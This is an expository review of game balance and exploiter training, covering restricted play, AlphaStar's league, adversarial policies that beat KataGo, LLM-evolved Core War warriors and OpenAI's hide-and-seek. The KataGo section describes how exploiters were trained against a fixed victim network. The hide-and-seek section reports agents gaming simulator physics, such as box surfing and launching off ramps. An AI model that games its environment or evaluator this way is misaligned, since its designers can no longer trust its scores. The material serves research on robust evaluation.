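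The pick rate would reveal the problem in that example, but it measures what players believe, and they can be wrong. In the 1981 Traveller tournament, almost everyone chose giant ships with enormous guns, and a designer who looked only at pick rates would have tried to weaken them. Options that players rarely use can also matter. Chess players move their knights much more often than their kings, but a player who couldn't move the king would be at a serious disadvantage. Even a threat that nobody carries out can affect a game if opponents avoid the moves it would punish.

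Asking expert players helps, but Sirlin warns that testers often insist that a strategy has no counter when it does. Finding the strongest strategy can take years, and the one that looks best during testing may only be the best that people have tried.

Changes based on such evidence can go badly wrong. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* mentions the League of Legends "Juggernaut patch", which caused major shifts its developers hadn't intended. The paper proposes predicting how an update will change players' favourite teams before the developer releases it, and tests the idea on past changes to Pokémon.

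### Restricted play

A more direct way to measure how much an option matters is to remove it. *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2012) proposes a match between two equally capable computer players, one of which follows a restriction, such as never using a certain card. The other player is told about the restriction and exploits it. The restricted player's win rate, counting a tie as half a win, shows how much the restriction hurts.

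The version of rock-paper-scissors with a well makes a small example. Well beats rock and scissors, and paper beats well. Without restrictions, two perfect players each have a win rate of 50%. Now forbid one player to throw paper. The opponent can throw well two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. If the restricted player throws well, the result is a tie two times in three and a loss otherwise, for an average of −1/3 of a point. Throwing scissors wins a third of the time and loses two-thirds, which also averages −1/3. Rock always loses. The restricted player can't do better than −1/3, and can guarantee that much by throwing well two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. This corresponds to a win rate of (1 − 1/3) / 2, or 33%. The same calculation for each throw gives:

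| forbidden throw | restricted player's win rate |
|---|---|
| rock | 50% |
| well | 44% |
| paper | 33% |
| scissors | 33% |

Forbidding rock does not lower a player's win rate, because well dominates rock. Forbidding well lowers the win rate less than one might expect, because rock is a partial substitute. The method can therefore understate the importance of a move that has a substitute. If a game had two identical kinds of dynamite, a designer who forbade them one at a time would see no change in the win rate and conclude that neither mattered, even though forbidding both would reduce it to zero.

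Forcing a player to do something simple is often more useful for finding degenerate strategies. A player who must always throw "well" loses every round to an opponent who knows it, but one who must always throw "dynamite" still gets 50%, because an opponent who knows it can at best tie. Other restrictions can make a player choose moves at random, look only one move ahead, or ignore what the opponent does for the first several rounds. If such a player does well against a strong opponent, the game doesn't require much planning or adaptation.

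Jaffe and colleagues tried the method on Monsters Divided, a card game they were developing to teach fractions to schoolchildren. Each player has a red card worth 1, a green card worth 1/2 and a blue card worth 1/6, and both choose a card at the same time. The colours determine whether the highest fraction wins, the lowest, or the one closest to 1/2. Players also have "power cards", which add to a fraction or multiply it. The researchers wanted to choose a pair of power cards that kept all three colours useful. Their tool calculated perfect play under each restriction, and they tried about twenty sets of cards. These are some of the results:

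| power cards | restricted player's win rate | the researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +1/2 | without green 13.5%, without red 7.8%, without blue 7.4% | green is too weak |
| +2 | 10.8% without any one colour | the colours are about equally strong |
| ×2/3 | random play 12.0% | random play does too well |
| ×4 | random play 3.3%, without blue 6.8%, without red 11.6%, without green 12.4% | blue is too strong |
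| ×2/3 and ×4 | looking one move ahead 3.4% | too hard on simple players |
| ×2/3 and +1/2 | looking one move ahead 8.0% | ready for people to try |

The tool also showed that the ×2/3 card was almost useless on a player's own fraction when it was the only power card, since a player who never used it that way still won 47.4% of the time. The researchers estimate that the tool saved them up to twenty rounds of testing by hand.

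That estimate doesn't show that people would have noticed the same problems, since the reported results come from perfect computer players. Exact calculation also works only for small games. For larger ones, Jaffe proposes using a search program that plays well without advice from the designers, but the results would depend on how well it played each version. The method also tests only the restrictions that somebody thinks of, and nobody would have thought of forbidding a crew of 101. Designers can instead train exploiters, agents whose only job is to beat the current leader, and let them look for dominant strategies.

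### Searching for a balanced version automatically

Restricted play tells a designer what is wrong but leaves the repair to the designer. Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020), in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, automate the repair as well. ("Metagame" here means the contest between broad choices, such as which character to play, as opposed to individual moves.)

The designer writes down how often each character should beat each of the others and sets a range for every number the program may change, such as a character's health. The program picks a value for each number and creates computer players for the resulting game. These play many matches, and the program averages the squared differences between their win rates and the targets. It then uses all the results so far to choose more promising values, and repeats until the win rates are close enough to the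 targets or time runs out.

Hernandez and colleagues first had the program rediscover rock-paper-scissors by adjusting the payoffs, which took about 180 attempts. They then tried Workshop Warfare, a game in which two robots fight on a five-by-five grid. Torch bot has a short-range flame, Nail bot shoots in four directions, and Saw bot damages robots next to it. The program could adjust 16 numbers, which have about 67 trillion possible combinations.

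The researchers set two targets. In the "fair" version, every robot should beat every other half the time. In the "cyclic" version, each should have a 70% chance against one opponent and 30% against the other, which rewards a player who can guess what the opponent will choose. After 260 attempts for each target, the best versions had these win rates:

| | fair target | fair result | cyclic target | cyclic result |
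|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw against Torch | 50% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| Saw against Nail | 50% | 64% | 30% | 36% |
| Torch against Nail | 50% | 52% | 70% | 69% |

Hernandez and colleagues considered the cyclic result acceptable but the fair one unsatisfactory because Saw bot beat Nail bot too often. Each search took about 96 hours on an ordinary computer, including one stretch of 40 hours without improvement.

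The good matches are less certain than they look. Each win rate came from only 50 games, so chance alone would typically shift it by about 7 percentage points. The program also kept the best of 260 attempts, which favours versions with lucky results. Playing several hundred new games with the chosen version would show how much of the match was luck.

The search also found ways to hit the target that a designer might not want. In the fair version, one or two hits could destroy any robot, so matches were short. Saw bot's special ability lasted six units of time and was available again after three, which made it practically permanent. The target didn't rule this out. *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games* (Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem with automatically designed fighting games. The games met the numerical target even when people played them, but the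 players' experience wasn't necessarily what the researchers had expected.

The bigger limitation for a test designer is that all these numbers compare robots, not strategies for playing them. Suppose the best way to play every robot is to run into a corner and attack whatever comes near. The three robots could still beat one another exactly half the time, and the program would report a perfect result. Its computer players also had a fixed time limit for choosing moves, so a stronger player might find a strategy they missed. A designer could repeat the search with stronger players, or apply restricted play to the finished game.

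### Counting the options that are not outclassed

Some games have too many options to check every pairing. With 200 possible teams, there are 19,900 pairings, and many may never occur in the match records. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) describes a way to summarise the pairings with two tables that a neural network learns from match results.

The rating table gives each option a single number for its strength, much like an Elo rating. The counter table groups the options into a few categories and records how much better or worse each category does against each of the others than the ratings predict. Nine categories make only 36 pairs of different categories to examine.

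Lin uses the tables to calculate two measures of balance. The first is the number of options whose ratings are close enough to the top. The second, which takes counters into account, is the number of options that no other option outclasses.

The well game shows why the difference matters. If every throw meets every other equally often, paper and well each finish with two wins and a loss, while rock and scissors each finish with one win and two losses. Ratings alone would therefore put paper and well at the top and make the other two look equally weak. But scissors beats paper, while well dominates rock. Paper, scissors and well are the three throws that no other throw dominates, and adding dynamite would reduce that count to one.

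Lin applied the measures to the strategy game Age of Empires II and the online card game Hearthstone. A count like this applies Sirlin's criterion more directly than a list of win rates does, and designers could track it from one update to the next. It still depends on the matches people have played, so if nobody has tried the winning strategy yet, it won't appear in either table. The categories also involve some averaging, so an option with one unusual counter may look safer than it is.

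### Fair games and useful tests

These methods come from people who make games for entertainment. Becker and Goerlich reviewed eleven publications on balancing and found no agreed definition of balance, though everyone they discuss was writing about games for fun. Someone who wants to measure an ability can ignore some of the problems that worry those designers, but has to worry more about others.

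Unfair starting positions are among the easier problems to fix. Suppose that whoever moves first wins 70% of games between equally good agents. An evaluator can have each pair of agents play two games and swap seats for the second, so that equal agents average 50%. A better agent that wins 80% of its games when it moves first and 40% when it moves second averages 60%, and the advantage of moving first cancels out. Sirlin notes that shooting games with different goals for each team often have the teams switch sides for the same reason.

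Swapping who goes first keeps the comparison fair, but even here it may not be very informative. If the first player wins 99% of the time regardless of who is playing, both agents will average close to 50%, and it will take many games to see any difference between them.

Swapping seats does not remove a strategy that makes skill irrelevant. In the dynamite game, both players already have the same options, and two competent players tie whichever seat they take. Canvas' *Level 12.0*, a lesson from a game design course, points out that a designer who makes both sides identical still has to check for a dominant strategy.

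However, useless options may improve a test. Mark Rosewater, a designer of Magic: The Gathering, defends printing weak cards partly because they test whether players can tell which cards are good. Sirlin calls that argument silly, since weak cards make a game harder to learn without making it more interesting. But a researcher who wants to measure how well an agent judges unfamiliar options needs to include some bad ones.

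The two aims can require opposite changes. Jaffe and colleagues rejected one pair of power cards because a player who looked only one move ahead won just 3.4% of games against a perfect opponent. They thought that was too discouraging for children, and chose cards that raised the figure to 8.0%. The rejected cards would have been better for a test of planning.

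## Opponents trained to defeat the leader in StarCraft, Go and Core War

Exploiters, which are agents trained only to beat the current leader, can help find dominant strategies and make the leader stronger. Many of the strongest game-playing programs learn through self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves, which can leave weaknesses that their ratings don't show.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

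A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by always training against its latest version can end up back where it started. If it begins with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, even though each version beats the one before. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems*, compare this to an agent chasing its own tail and point out that a series of different opponents isn't necessarily a diverse one.

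Garnelo and colleagues prove that if one skill number decides every result, as Elo assumes, a small improvement against one opponent never makes a player worse against another. It can in a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who trains against rock moves towards paper and does worse against scissors.

One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train each new version against an equal mix of all earlier ones. If the first two versions play rock and paper, the best response to the mix is paper again, which averages half a point per round, while scissors averages zero. Scissors does better only once papers outnumber rocks by more than two to one. The newest version keeps changing, but the mix of all versions gradually approaches the equilibrium of one-third each of rock, paper and scissors.

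Self-play can also settle on a narrow way of playing. A StarCraft program that never attacks early won't face early attacks from its own copies, so it may not learn to defend against them. It can keep improving at long games without its training results revealing this weakness.

### Early attacks in the StarCraft bot competitions

In StarCraft, players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. Spending resources on workers gives a player more to spend later in the game. A player can instead "rush" by spending almost everything on cheap fighters and attacking before the opponent is ready.

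Programmers have entered bots in annual StarCraft competitions since 2010. *StarCraft Bots and Competitions*, by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues, reviews the contests up to 2015. Overmind won the main event of the first contest, held at the AIIDE conference on AI in entertainment, by building up a large group of fast flying units. Afterwards many programmers, including Overmind's own team, realised that a rush beat this plan quite easily. The team entered a different bot in 2011 and came seventh.

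The top three StarCraft bots in 2011 formed a cycle. Over 30 rounds, the winner, Skynet, beat the runner-up, UAlbertaBot, 26 times. UAlbertaBot beat third-placed AIUR 29 times, and AIUR beat Skynet 19 times. Their ranking therefore depended partly on their results against the other ten bots.

From 2012, the AIIDE organisers let bots save notes about their opponents and read them in later rounds. Six of the ten entrants, including the top four, used the notes to choose strategies. AIUR, for example, first picked at random from six "moods", such as rushing or defending, and then favoured the ones that had worked against the same opponent. In 2015 its win rate rose from 63% after 20 rounds to 73% after 90. That rise is a better measure of adaptation than AIUR's fifth-place finish.

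ZZZKBot, the runner-up in the 2015 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, used the same rush in every game and won 87.8% of them, according to the organisers' report. The winner, tscmoo, had nearly a dozen strategies and learned which to use, and it won 88.5%. If the tournament had stopped at the number of games played in 2014, ZZZKBot would have come first. It did win a similar competition at another conference, CIG, in 2015.

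The rush worked because few of the bots could defend with their workers. Djem5, an expert human player, scouted ZZZKBot's base with a worker, saw the attack coming and easily stopped it with defensive cannons. ZZZKBot rushed again in the next game and lost the same way. The rush was a degenerate strategy in that field of bots but not in StarCraft generally, so the remedy was to add opponents that could defend against it, without changing the rules.

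UAlbertaBot came fourth with a win rate of 80.2%, but it was the only bot that won more than half its games against every other entrant. It would have won the tournament under the rule Garnelo and colleagues propose, which judges an agent by its worst result.

People also built bots to beat a particular leader. Xelnaga, a modified version of AIUR, relied on invisible fighters that could kill Skynet's workers. Skynet won the 2012 CIG tournament, but Xelnaga beat it in about 70% of their games on maps with three starting positions. Xelnaga finished outside the top five in a field of ten and consistently lost to AIUR. Churchill and colleagues conclude that designing a bot to beat a top bot often produces a restricted strategy that fails against other bots.

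### AlphaStar's league

A specialist like Xelnaga is a poor competitor but a useful training partner, because the leader has to fix the weakness that the specialist exploits to stop losing to it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind used this idea to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the sequel, StarCraft II.

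Every agent first learned to imitate people from a collection of 971,000 recorded games. It then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that lead to wins. During this stage, the agents played in a league with frozen copies of one another. The league had twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three races:

| | main agent | main exploiter | league exploiter |
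|---|---|---|---|
| number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| purpose | become a strong all-round player | find weaknesses in the current main agents | find weaknesses shared by the whole league |
| opponents | itself, past players and past exploiters | main agents | all past players |
| when it adds a frozen copy to the league | every 2 billion steps | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
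| returns to the imitation stage | never | after adding each copy | a quarter of the time after adding a copy |

Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players of every type. The remaining 15% went to past main exploiters and to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. A main exploiter that was winning less than 20% of the time could practise on earlier, easier versions of the main agents.

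The league chose past players by a method called prioritised fictitious self-play. It gave agent A an opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum covers every candidate C. The usual choice of f was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, with p a positive number, so opponents that A often loses to came up most. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about A's own strength, and the league used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. Suppose A has three possible opponents and beats them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. They would get these shares of its games:

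| | beaten 90% of the time | beaten 50% | beaten 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal mix | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f(x) = (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| f(x) = x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The weighting matters because only a few opponents in a large league may use a given exploit. An agent that always beats 99 opponents and always loses to one wins 99% of its games if it plays them all equally often, so it has little to gain from fixing the problem. With f(x) = (1 − x)², it plays only the opponent it loses to.

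Training took 44 days and created almost 900 players. The final agents then played people online under anonymous accounts and reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three races. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with one race. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters. Besides an Elo rating, they recorded each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over training:

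| opponents | rating | lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| equal mix of past versions | 1143 | 69% |
| weighted mix | 1273 | 70% |
| self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| half self-play, half weighted mix | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced nearly the best rating, 21 points below the combination's. But the agent often lost to some earlier version of itself, and the rating did not show this.

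Next they added exploiters. Besides the main agents' rating, they measured how well each league as a whole did against the others when each used its least exploitable mix of agents:

| league | main agents' rating | score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| with main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| with league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

The paper's Elo formula uses e in place of 10, so a lead of 284 points means winning about two games in three. The true benefit may be smaller, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and a league that trained with exploiters had already met opponents of that kind.

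Human games mattered even more than exploiters. Without any human data, the agent's rating fell from 1540 to 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's built-in "very easy" bot. Learning to use a new type of unit takes thousands of correct steps, and random experiments almost never produce them. The exploiters also started by imitating human players and were repeatedly reset to that starting point, so they were more likely to find weaknesses that a human strategy could exploit.

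There is some evidence that the finished agents were hard to exploit. The main exploiters did worse against them as training went on, and the main agents improved against 17 held-out strategies, such as an early attack with cannons. But Vinyals and colleagues note that the online games don't directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. Players didn't know whom they were facing, and the researchers stopped one test after 50 games because players had begun to identify the account. Garisto (2019) reported that Dave Churchill, who also organised the AIIDE competition, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. The 2015 bots had that problem against amateurs, who could find a bot's small mistakes after a game or two and win most of the remaining games.

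### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. A simple winning trick seems unlikely because the rules are short, both sides have the same options, and people have studied the game for centuries. KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human.

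Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained exploiters against KataGo. The exploiters could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, they could also query KataGo's neural network on any position, but they couldn't see its weights, which stayed fixed.

An ordinary self-play program plans ahead by assuming its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The exploiter instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It started from random play and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched further ahead.

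The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo playing without search. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the exploiter took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The exploiter claimed one corner and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed as if the game were settled, and the exploiter passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. A human opponent would have captured those stones.

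As a defence, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The exploiter then lost all 1,000 of its games. So far this resembles the repair ban in Traveller, where a small rule also removed a particular trick.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new exploiter against the repaired KataGo. It took far more computing, about 14% of KataGo's own training, and it found something entirely different. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically gave itself a better than 99% chance of winning until very late, often until one move before the capture. The new exploiter won every one of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move helped less than one might expect:

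| positions KataGo examined per move | exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 96% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million would take it over an hour per move on good home hardware.

Both exploiters were bad at Go, and human amateurs beat them. The results form a cycle in which the exploiters beat KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and amateurs beat the exploiters. A rating based only on games against KataGo would not show this. The ring exploiter won 97.3% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which by the usual Elo formula would put it more than 600 points above a superhuman program.

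Whether the ring attack counts as a degenerate strategy depends on the environment. The exploiter would do badly in a Go tournament that included amateurs. But a test that measured Go skill only by win rate against KataGo would fail, even though the game is fair and KataGo is superhuman, because the attack would get a nearly perfect score with very little skill at Go.

KataGo's weakness also appeared in two other superhuman programs. Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the exploiter was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of the program it was playing. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the exploiter's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start,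 normally an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old exploiter won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% of 40 games when it examined 100,000. The exploiter still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

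The defence increased the computing an attacker needed for each percentage point of win rate, and the researchers think that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical. Their results up to that point show only that a program can become immune to one attacker while remaining vulnerable to a close variant of the same attack.

### Core War's loose cycle

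The exploiters in StarCraft and Go were neural networks that took a lot of compute to train. The same kind of contest takes much less compute in Core War, because the players are short programs.

Core War dates from 1984. Its programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. They take turns running one instruction each and can overwrite any cell, including the opponent's code or their own. A warrior dies if it runs a DAT instruction, which only holds data. The last warrior running wins. A warrior can split into several processes that take turns, and an opponent must then stop all of them.

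Three common approaches in Core War form a rough cycle, which players compare to rock-paper-scissors. A bomber blindly writes DAT instructions throughout memory. A replicator keeps copying itself and tends to beat a bomber because it makes copies faster than the bombs destroy them. A scanner searches for enemy code and attacks it thoroughly, which works well against a replicator whose copies are everywhere. A bomber tends to beat a scanner because it is often tiny and hard to find, and its bombs can cause the scanner to attack empty memory. These are only tendencies, since a good warrior can beat a poor one of the type that should defeat it, and many warriors combine approaches.

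In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write Core War programs, called warriors. The process begins with one warrior. In the first round, the model repeatedly rewrites programs to find one that beats that warrior. In each later round, it looks for a warrior that does well in a battle with all the previous winners, which stay unchanged.

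A warrior's score depends on how long it survives and how soon its rivals die. A battle of N warriors has N points, spread evenly over time, and the warriors alive at each moment share that moment's points equally. Suppose two warriors fight and one dies a quarter of the way through. They split the first half-point, and the survivor takes the remaining 1.5, so the final score is 1.75 to 0.25.

Within each round, the search avoids concentrating on one kind of program too early by sorting warriors into a grid according to how many processes they create and how much memory they use. A new warrior replaces the one in its square only if it scores higher. When the researchers removed the grid and kept only the best program, the search did significantly worse.

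The first experiment ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of these targets, at least one of the resulting programs won or tied, but the average program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors. Nearly every warrior had a weakness, but the programs that exploited it were specialists, so this didn't mean that Core War had collapsed onto one strategy.

The full method started from 96 human-written warriors and ran for many rounds. Kumar and colleagues tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-written ones, and the share they could beat or tie rose over the rounds. One of the best beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4%. Training against up to ten earlier winners in each round, instead of only the latest one, also reduced the number of three-way cycles among the winners by 77%.

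Warriors from the 96 independent runs also became more alike in behaviour, as measured by their scores against each of the human opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and appeared only in the statistics of many runs. According to the fitted curve, full convergence would take exponentially many rounds. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

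This could be an early sign of a dominant strategy, but there are other explanations. Warriors that beat more of the same 317 opponents will have more similar lists of scores, even if they win in different ways. The same language model also wrote all the programs, so the runs may share its tendencies. Repeating the experiment with other models would help to separate the model's influence from the game's.

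A designer could also look at what the successful programs have in common. On average, the best warriors created many processes and used little memory. The designer could then test restricted play by limiting one side's number of processes and measuring how far its win rate falls. If a program that only creates processes scored almost as well as the best ones, Core War would be a poor test of strategy. Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior that combines a replicator and a bomber, which suggests that winning takes more than creating processes.

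### Changing the evaluator along with the strategies

Digital Red Queen adds each round's winner to the pool of opponents. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also changes how much each opponent counts. It uses language models to improve programs that play capture the flag between two teams of three boats. The programs were 500 to 1,700 lines long, and the search began with four written by people.

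The FAMOU system changes its evaluator in three ways. It adds each new champion to the opponents that later programs have to face. It also finds the opponent that the champion does worst against and doubles that opponent's weight in the score. With five opponents at 20% each, the hardest would go up to 40% and the others would drop to 15%. Finally, it confirms promising programs with 20 games per opponent instead of relying on the quick three-game test. In early experiments, scores from three games had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so a search that relies on the short test will mostly select lucky programs.

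Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two systems that keep their opponents fixed. Using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they got these average win rates over three runs:

| | five opponents used in the search | five held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against familiar opponents but much worse against new ones, so anyone who saw only the results against familiar opponents would have picked the wrong system. A FAMOU program also came first in the contest's league with real boats and third in the simulated one.

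It is harder to tell which changes helped. Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, using another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and a score that combined win rate with winning margin. The full system scored 0.521. It scored 0.450 without added champions, 0.424 without extra weight on the hardest opponent, and 0.385 without the longer tests. With all three removed it scored 0.432, which is higher than with only the extra weight or only the longer tests removed.

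Each of these reduced versions ran only once. Three runs of the full system with the same model had a standard deviation of 0.108, and only the loss from dropping the longer tests is larger than that. FAMOU also used more compute than its rivals, because the comparison gave each system the same number of attempts but not the same number of games. The results support the evaluator changes as a package, and most clearly support playing enough games.

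Scores are hard to compare over time when the opponents change. A program that scores 60% against this month's opponents may be better than one that scored 70% against last month's. Li and colleagues tested every system on the same ten opponents at regular intervals, while the search used its own changing set. An environment could likewise keep a fixed set of opponents for comparing scores and a growing set for finding weaknesses.

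### Exploiters as a check before release

A designer can use the same methods to test an environment before anyone competes in it. The designer freezes the best available agent and trains exploiters to beat it.

Trying simple attacks first makes sense. Wang and colleagues tried several scripted attacks on KataGo, and one of them, playing white, won almost half its games before the passing rule was in place. Such a script takes little computing and might save a designer from starting a compute-intensive search for an obvious weakness.

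A successful exploiter gives the designer a strategy that anyone can replay and examine. The next step is to play it against unrelated agents and people to find out whether the weakness lies in the frozen agent or in the environment. In its original form, the ring attack did poorly against other Go programs and lost to amateurs, so changing the rules of Go would have been the wrong repair. A strategy that beats every strong agent and can be carried out by a short script suggests a flaw in the rules, the simulator or the scoring. Even a narrow exploit needs attention if the frozen agent will be a reference opponent, because competitors can look for the same weakness.

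A failed search for an exploit is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Game theorists measure how exploitable an agent is by how much the best possible opponent gains against it, beyond the result of perfect play on both sides. Any exploiter that a designer trains gives only a lower bound, since a better one may exist. In Go nobody can calculate the true value, because the game has around 10^172 possible positions. Many people had used and studied KataGo since 2019 without reporting either weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

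The better a search is at finding real weaknesses, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Designers can estimate how good a search is by planting a weakness, for example by putting a known bug back into the simulator or removing the passing rule from KataGo, and seeing whether the search finds it.

Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that an environment has a serious hole. If the search finds 90% of such holes, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it finds only 30%, the chance falls only to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%, which is weak grounds for releasing the environment. Even the 9% is probably too low, because the holes people think of planting may be easier to find than the ones they have missed.

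Whether a search finds a weakness also depends on how much computing it uses. The passing trick took 20 GPU-days to find, and the ring attack took 2,223. If the search had stopped after 20 GPU-days, the repaired KataGo might have seemed safe. The starting point can also limit a search. AlphaStar's exploiters began with human strategies, so they may have missed tricks that no person would try. Several searches with different starting points and methods give better coverage than one long search.

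Small samples can miss a weakness even after the search has found it. An exploiter that loses all 50 of its test games could still have a true win rate of around 6%. That may not matter in a tournament that averages results, but it does if an attacker can choose when to play or needs only one win.

All these searches rely on the agent under attack staying the same. An agent that keeps notes, as the StarCraft bots did, may lose a few games to an exploit and then change its strategy. To test such an agent, the exploiter has to play a whole series against it, with the notes carried over. In a match between tscmoo and Djem5, the AIIDE organisers forgot to copy tscmoo's notes after the first game. Without them, tscmoo again built no mobile defenders early in the second game, and lost.

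## Hide-and-seek and environments that change with the agents

AlphaStar's league kept supplying new opponents, but the game stayed the same. An environment can also vary its maps, objects and goals, so a trick that works in one task may fail in the next. Some environments create new tasks as the agents improve.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how agents at OpenAI learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab the nearest object and lock it in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

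A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders got 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both through self-play:

| strategy | who learned it | games played by then |
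|---|---|---|
| running away and chasing | both teams | early in training |
| building a fort from boxes | hiders | about 25 million |
| using a ramp to get into the fort | seekers | about 100 million |
| locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | hiders | about 110 million |
| riding a box to the fort | seekers | about 380 million |
| locking all the boxes first | hiders | about 458 million |

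The last figure comes from the article *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). Baker and colleagues had expected the game to end once the hiders locked the ramps, which seemed to leave the seekers without tools. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted the chasing and the forts, but not that the seekers would ride on boxes, which they named "box surfing".

To surf, a seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, so the seeker and the box slide across the arena together.

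Box surfing relies on a flaw in the simulator, but it didn't reduce the game to one simple strategy. It takes a long series of correct steps, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box. This was only partly effective, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Their reward kept falling even after they had learned the counter.

OpenAI wrote in its account of the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Packt Hub lists three other exploits from hide-and-seek. Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Others used a quirk in how objects collide to remove the ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

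Baker and colleagues discouraged running away by taking 10 points from agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square, which cancels ten steps of successful hiding. In a simpler version of the arena, agents also lost points for taking an object outside. These penalties removed the incentive for the exploits without changing the physics. They left box surfing in the game and counted it as one of the six stages. They could have removed it by letting agents push themselves only while standing on the ground.

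Changing the rules also made new strategies possible. In one variant, the seekers collected food pellets and the hiders lost points for each pellet taken. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, then walled them in with boxes. Improving the physics engine would not have stopped this, because the rules allowed it.

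### Whether variety produced the later stages

Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less variation between games:

| agents per team | boxes | walls | stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | none | 2 |
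| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | none | 2 |

In the last two versions, hiders settled on running away behind a box, using it as a movable shield. Baker and colleagues conclude that variety helps new strategies emerge. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because removing the walls also removes something to build forts against. With random walls, fixing the team size and the boxes did not change the number of stages.

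The simpler arena provides better evidence. Its inner walls never moved and only the positions of its doors changed, yet the agents still progressed through chasing, building forts, using ramps and defending against ramps. So useful walls may matter more than different walls each time. Training with one fixed set of walls in the main arena would help settle this.

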